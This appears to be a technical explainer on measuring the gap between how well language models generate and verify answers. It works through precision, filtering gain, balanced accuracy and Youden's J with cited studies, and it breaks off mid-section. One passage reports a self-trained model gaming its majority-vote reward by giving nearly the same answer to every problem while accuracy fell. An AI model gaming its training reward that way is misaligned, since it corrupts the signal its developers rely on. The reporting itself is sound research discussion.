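# Measuring the gap between generating and verifying answers in language models

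## Generators, verifiers and the several meanings of "gap"

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a language model produces correct answers and how well a model recognises them. Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factorisation, where checking a proposed set of prime factors takes a little multiplication, but finding the factors can take a very long search. Similarly, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that a language model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?"

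Researchers use "gap" for several formulas. A better verifier increases the gap under some of them and decreases it under others. One arithmetic problem can show why.

### Ten answers to one problem

Suppose an experimenter gives a language model the problem 17 × 24 ten times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ. Four answers are correct (408) and six are wrong. The model that produces the answers is the *generator* (some papers say "solver"). A second model, the *verifier*, reads the problem with each answer and accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier is not given the reference answer, which the experimenter uses only to grade these verdicts. When one model does both jobs, this is called *self-verification*.

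A verifier does not have to be a language model. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) also counts unit tests for code, majority votes among the sampled answers, and reward models (models trained to score answers) as verifiers.

Say the verifier accepts five of the ten answers, and two of those five are wrong:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | 2 | 4 | 6 |
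| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Everything else comes off this table:

- Base accuracy, p, is the share of answers that are correct: 4/10 = 0.40.
- The true positive rate, T, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts: 3/4 = 0.75.
- The false positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts: 2/6, or about 0.33.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 3/5 = 0.60.
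- The likelihood ratio, L, is T divided by F: 2.25.

T and precision are easy to confuse because both have the three correct, accepted answers as the numerator. T divides them by the total of the table's top row, which counts all correct answers, while precision divides them by the total of the left-hand column, which counts all accepted answers. Precision is the measure that matters to someone who receives only accepted answers.

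L connects the two. Before the verdict, the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 6. Among accepted answers they are 3 to 2, which is 2.25 times as high. In general

precision / (1 − precision) = L × p / (1 − p),

or, solved for precision, pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). When L is 1, acceptance carries no information, and this is equally true of a verifier that tosses a coin and of one that accepts everything. Precision also depends on the generator. With the same T and F but a generator that is right 90% of the time, precision would be 0.95, and the verifier would be no better than before.

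### Rejection sampling, best-of-N and pass@K

In *rejection sampling*, a system draws answers one at a time and submits the first one the verifier accepts. With no limit on the number of draws, the accuracy of the submitted answer equals the verifier's precision, so in the example it rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Real systems need a limit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) sets it at ten draws and keeps the last answer if the verifier rejects them all. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for a training method that discards answers scoring below a threshold and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

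*Best-of-N* fixes the number of draws in advance. The system samples N answers and submits the one the verifier scores highest or, if the verdicts are yes or no, a random one of the accepted answers. If the shares in the table are true probabilities and the system submits a random answer when the verifier rejects all N, accuracy is 0.50 for N = 2 and 0.59 for N = 5, and it never passes 0.60. Iyengar proves that precision is the limit for yes-or-no verdicts, however many answers the system draws. With graded scores, the limit is the precision at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average among accepted answers.

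*Pass@K*, also called coverage, is the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. It does not involve a verifier choosing among the answers. For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which gives 0.64 for K = 2 and 0.994 for K = 10 in the example. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with a single sample and 56% with 250. Code comes with tests that can pick out the working attempt, so the extra coverage turned into extra solved issues, which may not happen in other domains.

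Estimating pass@K by putting the observed share of correct answers into the formula gives figures that are consistently too low, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The usual method is to sample n answers, more than K, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. This is the share of all possible groups of K answers that contain at least one correct answer. For the ten answers above and K = 2, it comes to 0.67, against 0.64 from the naive formula. After training, pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, which is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports the whole curve.

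### What the number is for

Much of the interest in the gap comes from self-improvement. Song and colleagues analyse a scheme in which a model generates answers, filters them with its own verdicts and trains on those that remain. They show that one round raises accuracy by at least the gain from filtering, minus whatever the model loses in imitating the filtered answers. If filtering gains nothing, this result does not guarantee any improvement.

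Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried a version of this with the majority vote as verifier. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with the most common of its own answers, without using any labels. Accuracy on held-out competition problems had roughly doubled at its peak. On one training set, however, accuracy began to fall after about 400 to 600 steps, while the model's self-assigned reward rose sharply, because giving nearly the same final answer to every problem earned a perfect score. The majority vote was therefore no longer an informative verifier, as it had been at the start, which suggests that a gap measured only before training is a poor guide to how long training will keep working.

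A more mundane reason is that verifiers take computation to run. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that beating a plain majority vote can take 10 to 128 times the computation per query. That computation could instead go toward more samples or a stronger generator. Every fixed rule for allocating computation that Iyengar tested, including "use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best allocation in at least one setting.

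Another meaning of "gap" concerns whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) calls this the "generator-discriminator gap", a name it credits to Alex Gray. The researchers compared the average quality of a model's answers with the quality of whichever of two answers the model's own discriminator preferred. The difference was positive on every task except those the model could not do at all. To see how a human supervisor could benefit from this ability, they also measured how well the model's written critiques identified poor answers. On summarisation the discriminator did better than the critiques, so the model could detect flaws that it did not put into words. On addition and reading comprehension the critiques did better.

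### Three quantities under one name

Davidson and colleagues complain that researchers speak of "the" gap in recall, reasoning, code and aesthetic judgement without a shared vocabulary. They propose sorting gaps by subject matter into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. That helps, but there is also confusion about how gaps are calculated, which can arise with any subject.

Some researchers subtract generation accuracy from *verification accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right. In the example, the verifier judges seven of ten answers correctly (it accepts three correct ones and rejects four wrong ones) and the generator gets four right, so the difference is 0.30. This is the most literal reading of "better at checking than at producing". However, the two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but almost no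 multiplications.

Others measure how much filtering improves accuracy. This *filtering gain* is the accuracy among the answers that the verifier keeps minus base accuracy, or 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in the arithmetic example. Song and colleagues define their gap this way, and the "verifier gain" of Lu and colleagues is the same idea with precision as the first term. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, adapt it to short stories, which can't simply be marked correct or incorrect. Their gap is the quality of the story a model picks from N of its own minus the quality of a single sampled story, as judged by a stronger model. They found that this gap grew with N. In the arithmetic example, it also grows, from 0.10 at N = 2 toward 0.20 as N increases, so two groups using identical models but different N would report different gaps.

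A third group counts correct answers that the generator produced but the verifier failed to pick. This *selection shortfall* is coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" in this sense. The ten answers include a correct one, so coverage on this problem is 1. A random accepted answer is right with probability 0.60, so the shortfall is 0.40. Iyengar reports a large shortfall on the MATH benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as generator, where coverage reaches 98% while majority-voting accuracy stays near 43%.

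Now keep the ten answers and swap the verifier for a perfect one, or for a useless one that accepts everything:

| Verifier | Verification accuracy minus base accuracy | Filtering gain | Selection shortfall | Share of the ten answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| The one above | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

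A better verifier produces a larger filtering gain and a smaller selection shortfall. In this example the two add up to 0.60 in every row, because together they make up the difference between base accuracy and coverage. Saad-Falcon and colleagues present a smaller gap as progress, while Motwani and colleagues report as good news that the larger of their two models has the larger gap. These findings don't conflict, because the two groups use "gap" for different quantities. A reported gap of 20 points therefore means little unless the reader knows which subtraction produced it.

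In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) replace correctness with the model's own uncertainty, computed from the probability the model assigns to a response. Their gap is the average uncertainty of a single response minus that of a selected one. They justify this by a strong correlation between uncertainty and capability, but a confident mistake still counts as a good response on this measure.

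### Agreement between the two roles

The *generator–validator gap* is different from the generation–verification asymmetry, despite the similar name. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from ChatGPT in September 2023: it answered "what is 7+8" with 15, then called "7+8=15" false. The paper measures generator–validator consistency, the share of cases in which a model's verdict agrees with what the same model has just generated, regardless of whether either is correct. The online reading list *Generator-Validator Gap* nonetheless treats the term as another name for the generation–verification asymmetry and lists the paper as direct evidence for it.

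In its simplest form, consistency in self-verification is the share of its own answers that a model accepts. The last column of the table above shows two problems with this measure: the verifier that accepts everything gets a perfect score, and the flawless one gets only 0.40 because it correctly rejects six bad answers. Li and colleagues designed their tests to avoid the first of these problems. On some tasks, they ask the generator for a deliberately wrong answer half of the time, so a consistent validator has to say "false" to those answers. On others, they have the validator choose between two texts in random order. Guessing then scores 50%. In tests from June 2023, GPT-4 scored 76% and the open model Alpaca-30B scored 60%.

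The repair keeps a validator from scoring well without checking the answers, but the score still doesn't measure correctness. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B for consistency over three rounds, which raised its consistency score on trivia questions from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the generator's accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5% and the validator's from 65.4% to 69.6%.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test of agreement, comparing the generator and validator over a whole range of candidate answers rather than only the answer the model gives. It measures the correlation, across candidates, between the generator's log-odds of producing each one and the validator's log-odds of saying yes to it. In the paper's examples, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, ranks "fruit" first among continuations of "Olives are a kind of" but answers no when asked whether olives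 are fruit. Conversely, it answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of".

On category questions like these, the correlation was 0.76. Training the validator to rank candidates as the generator does raised it to 0.94, but the chance that the validator scored a correct pairing above a wrong one fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

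## Verification accuracy and the effect of class imbalance

Verification accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so unlike a consistency score, it depends on whether the answers are correct. Most people would take "85% accurate as a judge" to mean this measure. But a verifier that makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates can have an accuracy of 36% with one generator and 91% with another.

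### The accuracy formula

A verdict is right if the verifier accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Correct answers make up a share p of the total and the verifier accepts a fraction T of them, which gives pT. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − p and the verifier rejects a fraction 1 − F of them (the *true negative rate*), which gives (1 − p)(1 − F). So

verification accuracy = pT + (1 − p)(1 − F).

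For the ten multiplication answers this comes to 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.70, as before.

T and F describe the verifier, but p is the generator's base accuracy. A verifier that accepts every answer has T = F = 1 and an accuracy of p, and one that rejects every answer has an accuracy of 1 − p. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, for which a rater who blindly accepts every answer is 90% accurate.

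Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests, where p is the prevalence of a disease, T is the test's sensitivity and 1 − F is its specificity. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, rearrange the formula as

accuracy = (1 − F) + p × [T − (1 − F)].

Accuracy therefore rises with p if T is larger than the true negative rate, and falls with p if T is smaller. One of their examples is the exercise electrocardiogram, which has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 91% for coronary disease. The test is right 89% of the time in a group where 5% of patients have the disease, but 63% of the time in a group where 90% have it.

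Lu and colleagues find that solver accuracy and verifier accuracy correlate strongly across their nine benchmarks, and conclude that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify. That may be true, but verifiers with a high true positive rate and a low true negative rate would produce some of this correlation even if they were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones on every benchmark.

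### Two verifiers whose ranking reverses

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, 900 correct and 100 wrong. Verifier A is lenient, with T = 0.99 and F = 0.80, so it accepts 891 of the correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones. Verifier B is stricter, with T = 0.80 and F = 0.10, so it accepts 720 correct answers and 10 wrong ones.

A's accuracy is (891 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.911, and B's is (720 + 90) / 1,000 = 0.810. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of T and the true negative rate, reverses the ranking, with A at (0.99 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.595 and B at (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.850. A has the higher plain accuracy because it accepts nearly every answer and 90% of the answers are correct. If the generator were right less than about 79% of the time, B would have the higher plain accuracy too.

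Precision and F1, two other common scores, also move with base accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and T, which works out as 2pT / (pT + (1 − p)F + p). The table gives all three for the same two verifiers with weaker and stronger generators:

| Base accuracy | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.358 | 0.880 | 0.236 | 0.667 | 0.382 | 0.727 |
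| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.850 | 0.553 | 0.889 | 0.710 | 0.842 |
| 0.9 | 0.911 | 0.810 | 0.918 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.883 |

B has higher precision than A in every row, because precision at a given base accuracy depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is 1.24 for A and 8 for B. Precision is still a poor way to compare verifiers used with different generators, because A's precision at p = 0.9 is higher than B's at p = 0.5.

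F1 also doesn't count correct rejections. At p = 0.9, a verifier that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.947, higher than B's. The ranking depends on which class the researcher labels "positive". If wrong answers are the positive class, F1 at p = 0.9 becomes 0.31 for A and 0.49 for B.

### Judges in published tables

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, had GPT-4o judge solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The solutions came from a small model, Nemotron-1.5B, and a stronger one, Polaris-4B, which each made 64 attempts at every problem. These are the results on the 2025 competition when the judge saw each solution without the reasoning that preceded it (the last column is the average of the two before it):

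| Generator | Base accuracy | Judge's accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 35.0% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| Polaris-4B | 75.4% | 73.0% | 85.1% | 34.4% | 59.8% |

The judge's accuracy is 14 points higher on the stronger model's solutions, but its balanced accuracy is practically the same. In both cases, giving the same verdict every time would have been more accurate. Rejecting every Nemotron solution scores 65.0%, and accepting every Polaris solution scores 75.4%.

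Liang and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement to an "optimistic bias". The judge often accepts wrong solutions, and a stronger generator gives it fewer of them. This explains only part of the rise, most of which comes from the judge becoming more lenient. If it had accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rates as it did for Nemotron, its accuracy on Polaris's solutions would have been 60.2%, just one point higher than on Nemotron's. Its actual rates imply that it accepted about 48% of Nemotron's solutions and 80% of Polaris's, and leniency raises accuracy when three-quarters of the solutions are correct. With Nemotron's mix of solutions, the more lenient rates would have lowered its accuracy to 52%.

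The same table contains a reversal like that of A and B. Liang and colleagues propose a verifier that classifies a solution by comparing changes in the generator's internal activations with those from past successes and failures. On Polaris's solutions to the 2024 competition, their verifier is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o (81.1% against 80.1%), but its balanced accuracy is lower (70.4% against 73.7%). It leads on both measures in the other three comparisons, so the paper's general result holds under either metric, but its claim of a consistent advantage fails under balanced accuracy.

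Models commonly accept too many answers as correct when verifying. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six vision-language models check their own answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, the false positive rate was higher than the rate at which the model rejected correct answers.

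Other verifiers err in the opposite direction. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed a task, such as fixing a software bug. Every model's programs were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, with true positive rates between 21% and 70% and true negative rates between 79% and 96%. The benchmark has 1,566 correct test cases and 3,427 wrong ones, so a program that rejects everything would have a plain accuracy of 69%. Yin and colleagues instead add the two rates and subtract 100, so a program that always gives the same verdict scores 0. On this scale DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 40.5 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scores 22.8, although both would have a plain accuracy of about 74% when their rates are weighted by the numbers of correct and wrong cases.

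### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Yin and colleagues use *Youden's J*, expressed as a percentage. J equals T − F, so it is 0 for a verifier that accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate and 1 for a perfect verifier. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2, so it always ranks verifiers in the same order as J, and neither formula includes p.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends these measures for choosing a judge that will estimate how often different models succeed (or break a rule). If a model's true success rate is x, the judge passes a share Tx + F(1 − x) of its answers. Two models whose success rates differ by Δx will then appear to differ by J × Δx. Suppose two models succeed 80% and 90% of the time. Verifier A, with a J of 0.19, passes 95.2% and 97.1% of their answers, so the ten-point difference appears as 1.9 points. Verifier B, with a J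 of 0.70, passes 66% and 73%, a difference of seven points. Neither verifier's figures match the true success rates, but B makes the difference easier to detect.

Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, and the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scores higher on plain accuracy and F1, but the first scores higher on J, 0.61 to 0.49. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices like this one, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. However, the simulation is a weaker argument than the algebra because its judges are unusual. Collot and colleagues drew both error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges accept negatives more often than positives.

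If T and F are known, one can also correct the judge's estimate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, start from the share q of answers that the judge accepts and recover the success rate as (q − F) / (T − F). Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies any sampling error in q, T or F. Estimating T and F also requires human labels, and one could use those labels to grade a random sample of answers directly. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate how many labels direct grading needs for each label that the judge needs, at the same precision:

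label efficiency = p(1 − p)J² / [p√(T(1 − T)) + (1 − p)√(F(1 − F))]².

A judge saves labels only if its label efficiency is above 1. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with an accuracy of 0.84. GPT-5.5 gets 80.5% of the questions right, so accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate, and the label efficiency was 0.25. Using the judge therefore takes four times as many labels as doing without it. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was only a little higher, at 0.89, but label efficiency was 1.45. Only 6 of the 56 pairings on this test had a label efficiency above 1, even though the calculation assumes unlimited free verdicts and a supply of answers already known to be correct or wrong.

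At p = 0.9, the formula gives a label efficiency of 0.19 for verifier A and 0.29 for verifier B. B's label efficiency is only about one and a half times A's, although its J is nearly four times as large, because A accepts correct answers so consistently that its T takes few labels to estimate. A higher J improves label efficiency if other things are equal, but they often differ between verifiers.

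Both uses of J assume that a verifier's error rates stay the same from one generator to the next, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o's error rates changed in the AIME example. Its J was about 0.19 with both generators, whose base accuracies differ by 40 points, so stable error rates would have produced a difference of about 8 points in the share of solutions it accepted. The actual difference was 32 points. GPT-4o's greater leniency with the more accurate generator brought the measured difference closer to the true one, but changes in leniency won't necessarily do so in other cases. Models that judge their own answers are a particular concern, because Jin and colleagues found that the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the verifier had produced it, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors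 were.

### Balancing the test set

Researchers can balance the sample instead of changing the metric. Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are identical when there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from each generator and kept eight, four correct and four wrong where possible. If there were fewer than four correct answers, they kept all of them and filled the remaining places with wrong ones, and vice versa. The sample is therefore still unbalanced on problems that a generator nearly always solves or nearly always fails. This is one reason to report balanced accuracy too, which they do.

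Taking the same number of wrong answers from each problem also changes how much each error counts. If the generator failed 4 times out of 64 on one problem and 60 times out of 64 on another, each error on the first is 15 times as likely to enter the test as each error on the second.

Balancing controls how many wrong answers a verifier sees, but not how hard they are to spot. To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured the true negative rate only on problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once, using one randomly chosen wrong answer per generator for each problem. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B still rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models tend to make mistakes within an otherwise coherent argument, whereas weaker models' answers often contain contradictions. Wrong answers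 written by researchers can also differ in difficulty. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than "London".

Zhu and colleagues also balance their test by difficulty. To test whether a model's written justification helps a rater judge its answer, they first recorded the rater's verdict without the justification. They then divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was correct and whether the first verdict was right. Their score is the average of the rater's accuracy in the four groups after it has seen the justification. Training the open model Tulu3.1-8B raised its accuracy on school mathematics by up to 56 points but hardly changed this score. Between two stages of the training, the rater's accuracy on wrong answers that it had accepted at first fell from 0.72 to 0.60. An average over all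 answers could easily have hidden that decline, since wrong answers become rarer as a model improves.

### Subtracting the best constant guess

Davidson and colleagues use plain accuracy but subtract the score a verifier could get without looking at the answers. If α is the share of candidate answers that are wrong, a verifier that always gives the more likely verdict scores max(α, 1 − α). To score above zero after the subtraction, a verifier must be more than 90% accurate at α = 0.1 and more than 50% accurate at α = 0.5.

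For verifiers A and B, α is 0.1 and the corrected scores are 0.011 and −0.090. The correction shows that A's 91% accuracy is unimpressive, but it can't change the ranking because it subtracts the same amount from every verifier's score on the same test. The maximum corrected score also depends on the class mix. A perfect verifier scores 0.5 on a balanced test but only 0.1 when α is 0.1, so corrected scores from tests with different mixes are not comparable.

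B's negative score means that it is worse than accepting every answer, if somebody has to act on every verdict and every mistake is equally bad. B makes 190 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, while accepting everything makes 100. There is a reasonable case for measuring verifiers this way. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper on antibody tests, argues that correct classification of their samples matters most to patients, and that sensitivity and specificity are only means to that end.

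Whether A or B is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A makes 80 false acceptances and 9 false rejections, while B makes 10 and 180. B is better if a false acceptance is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false rejection. This is often true in rejection sampling, because rejecting a correct answer only means drawing another one, whereas accepting a wrong answer ends the search. Balanced accuracy also weights the two kinds of mistake. At p = 0.9 it counts one false acceptance as much as nine false rejections, because there are nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones, but this weighting may not reflect how bad each mistake is in the application.

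### Subtracting generation accuracy

For a model that judges single answers of its own, Davidson and colleagues define the gap as verification accuracy minus base accuracy. From the accuracy formula,

verification accuracy − p = (1 − p)(1 − F) − p(1 − T).

This measure is the share of answers that the verifier rightly rejects minus the share it wrongly rejects. In the multiplication example, the verifier rejected four wrong answers and one correct one, which gives (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.30. At p = 0.9, the difference is 0.011 for verifier A and −0.090 for verifier B, the same values that the constant-guess correction gives. By this measure, B is worse at verifying than the generator is at generating, even though keeping only the answers B accepts would raise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.986.

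With a weak generator, the error goes the other way and inflates the gap. If p is 0.05, a coin toss gives a gap of 0.45 and a verifier that rejects everything gives 0.90, though neither can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The coin toss shows a gap because chance accuracy is one half for a yes-or-no verdict and nearly zero for an open answer. Chance accuracy for generating answers to multiple-choice questions falls in between, at about 0.10 for the ten-option questions that make up much of MMLU-Pro.

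Raw accuracy can show a gap between generation and verification even when a model can't recognise any fact that it can't also produce. Suppose a language model knows a fraction k of some set of facts and guesses on the rest. It gets k of the open questions right. On a balanced test of yes-or-no questions it gets k + (1 − k)/2 right, since half its guesses succeed. The difference is (1 − k)/2, which falls from 0.5 to zero as the model learns more, so a gap seems to close with training. Subtracting the 0.5 that a constant guess would score overcorrects, because verification then scores k/2 against k for generation. J gives k for both, so the difference is zero. Real models have partial knowledge and don't fit this model exactly, but it is a useful baseline for the factual-recall experiments of Davidson and colleagues, in which gaps open and close during training.

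Dividing the accuracies instead of subtracting them has the same flaw. When p is 0.1, a verifier that rejects every answer gets a ratio of 9, but when p is 0.9, even a perfect verifier gets only about 1.11. Lu and colleagues partly rely on this ratio to sort benchmarks into those that are easier and harder to verify, though they also compare the improvement from filtering, which is better evidence.

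Shafayat and colleagues avoid the mismatch by defining verification accuracy as how often the verifier picks a correct answer from several that the generator produced. Picking at random gives the same accuracy as generating a single answer, so a verifier with no information has an expected gap of zero, whether the generator is weak or strong.

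## Improvement after filtering by a verifier

The filtering gain compares accuracy after filtering with base accuracy. Both measure the accuracy of answers, not of the verifier's verdicts, so a verifier that accepts at random has an expected gain of zero with any generator. The filtering gain therefore avoids the main flaw in subtracting generation accuracy from verification accuracy, but it still depends on the generator and on how strict the verifier is.

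### Three definitions

Song and colleagues write J(f) for the average quality of generator f's answers over the problems in a task (this J has nothing to do with Youden's J). If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J(f) is simply base accuracy. A verifier g scores each answer, and a *weight function* w converts the score into a weight of zero or more. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities for each problem add up to 1 again, produces a new distribution, f[w]. The gap is

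gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

The simplest weight function is a threshold, which gives a weight of 1 to answers that score at least τ and 0 to the rest. In the multiplication example, each of the ten answers starts with a probability of 0.1. The five rejected answers drop to 0 and the five accepted ones rise to 0.2, which gives the same gap as before, 0.20.

The definition also covers softer filters, which reweight answers instead of discarding them. Some reinforcement learning methods penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Ideally, such training weights each answer by e^(s/β), where s is the verifier's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If accepted answers score 1 and rejected ones score 0, setting β to 1 gives an accepted answer about 2.7 times the weight of a rejected one. The gap is then 0.09, compared with 0.15 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 0.20 as β shrinks.

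Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus base accuracy, pooling the answers to all of a dataset's problems. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate precision for each problem from 64 answers and average over problems, which can give a different figure if the problems vary in difficulty. They call the improvement over base accuracy *verification gain*. If the verifier rejects all 64 answers, they use the accuracy of the unfiltered answers, so that problem's gain is zero. Song and colleagues' definition is undefined in this case because every weight is zero. Otherwise, the three definitions agree for a single problem and a yes-or-no verifier.

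They can also differ when verdicts are missing, for instance because the verifier runs out of space before reaching a conclusion. Lu and colleagues discard these outputs, while Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the base accuracy is 0.3. Its gain is 51 points. If one verdict in ten goes missing at random, the gain is still 51 points under the first rule but only 39 under the second, because the half-acceptances let in more wrong answers. A real system would probably treat a missing verdict as a rejection and draw another answer, which leaves the gain at 51. Yin and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy with no credit for a missing verdict, whether the answer is correct or wrong, so Youden's J would fall from 0.45 to about 0.31.

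### How the gain depends on base accuracy

For one problem and a yes-or-no verifier, the gain is precision minus p:

gain = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) − p.

Over a common denominator, the numerator is pT − p²T − p(1 − p)F, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(T − F). Therefore

gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The denominator is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the answers vary in correctness, and it is zero if they are all right or all wrong. Filtering therefore gains nothing if the generator always picks its most likely next word, because every answer is then the same. Song and colleagues found a smaller improvement when they set the sampling temperature to 0.5, and they attributed this to the answers being less varied.

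If T is smaller than F, the gain is negative, so filtering makes the results worse. The verifier is still informative, because the answers it rejects are more likely to be correct than the ones it accepts. Song and colleagues point out that a small set of labelled answers would be enough to tune the weights in this case, which could include reversing them.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by F leaves only the likelihood ratio L and the base accuracy:

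gain = p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (pL + 1 − p).

To find where the gain is largest, set the derivative with respect to p to zero. This gives (L − 1)p² + 2p − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is p = 1/(1 + √L). At that base accuracy, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to √L. Acceptance multiplies the odds by L, which makes them √L to 1. Precision is then √L/(1 + √L), and the largest possible gain is

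(√L − 1) / (√L + 1).

With L = 9, for example, the gain is largest at a base accuracy of 0.25, which filtering raises to 0.75. With L = 100, the largest gain is 82 points, at a base accuracy of 0.09. For any verifier better than chance, the gain peaks at a base accuracy below 0.5, and that base accuracy falls as the verifier improves.

This is what happens to one verifier, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, as the generator gets better:

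| Base accuracy | Verification accuracy | Precision | Filtering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.563 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.964 | 0.064 |

Verification accuracy rises from row to row, but the gain peaks at a base accuracy of 0.37 and then falls. A test on only the two weakest generators would show verification accuracy and gain rising together, while a test on only the two strongest would show the gain falling as verification accuracy rises. For a verifier with T = 0.7 and F = 0.1, verification accuracy instead falls from 0.88 in the first row to 0.72 in the last, while the gain again rises and then falls (0.34, 0.45, 0.38, 0.08).

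Filtering also widens the difference between two generators below the peak, because the better one gains more, and narrows it above the peak. The difference between the generators in the first two rows grows from 20 to 31 points, while the difference between those in the last two shrinks from 40 to 21. Zhou and colleagues report a case where the same verifier shrank the difference between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models by 75.5%. They attribute this to the weaker model's errors being easier to detect. That may well be the main reason, but if both models were above the peak, the difference would have shrunk somewhat even if their errors were equally easy to detect.

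Repeated filtering has the same limits. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. If a model imitated its filtered answers perfectly and L stayed at 3, the odds of a correct answer would triple in each round. A base accuracy of 0.30 would rise to 0.56, then 0.79, then 0.92. The gains would shrink only because there was less left to improve.

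Pass@K for large K fell over the rounds in the one model for which the researchers report it, which suggests that the model was settling on wrong answers to some problems. It did not fall when they filtered with the true answers instead of the model's verdicts. Filtering can't improve accuracy on a problem that a model always gets wrong, so a gap near zero doesn't show that the model has mastered the task.

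### The same balanced accuracy with different gains

Balanced accuracy doesn't determine the gain either. These two verifiers have the same balanced accuracy, and the generator has a base accuracy of 0.3:

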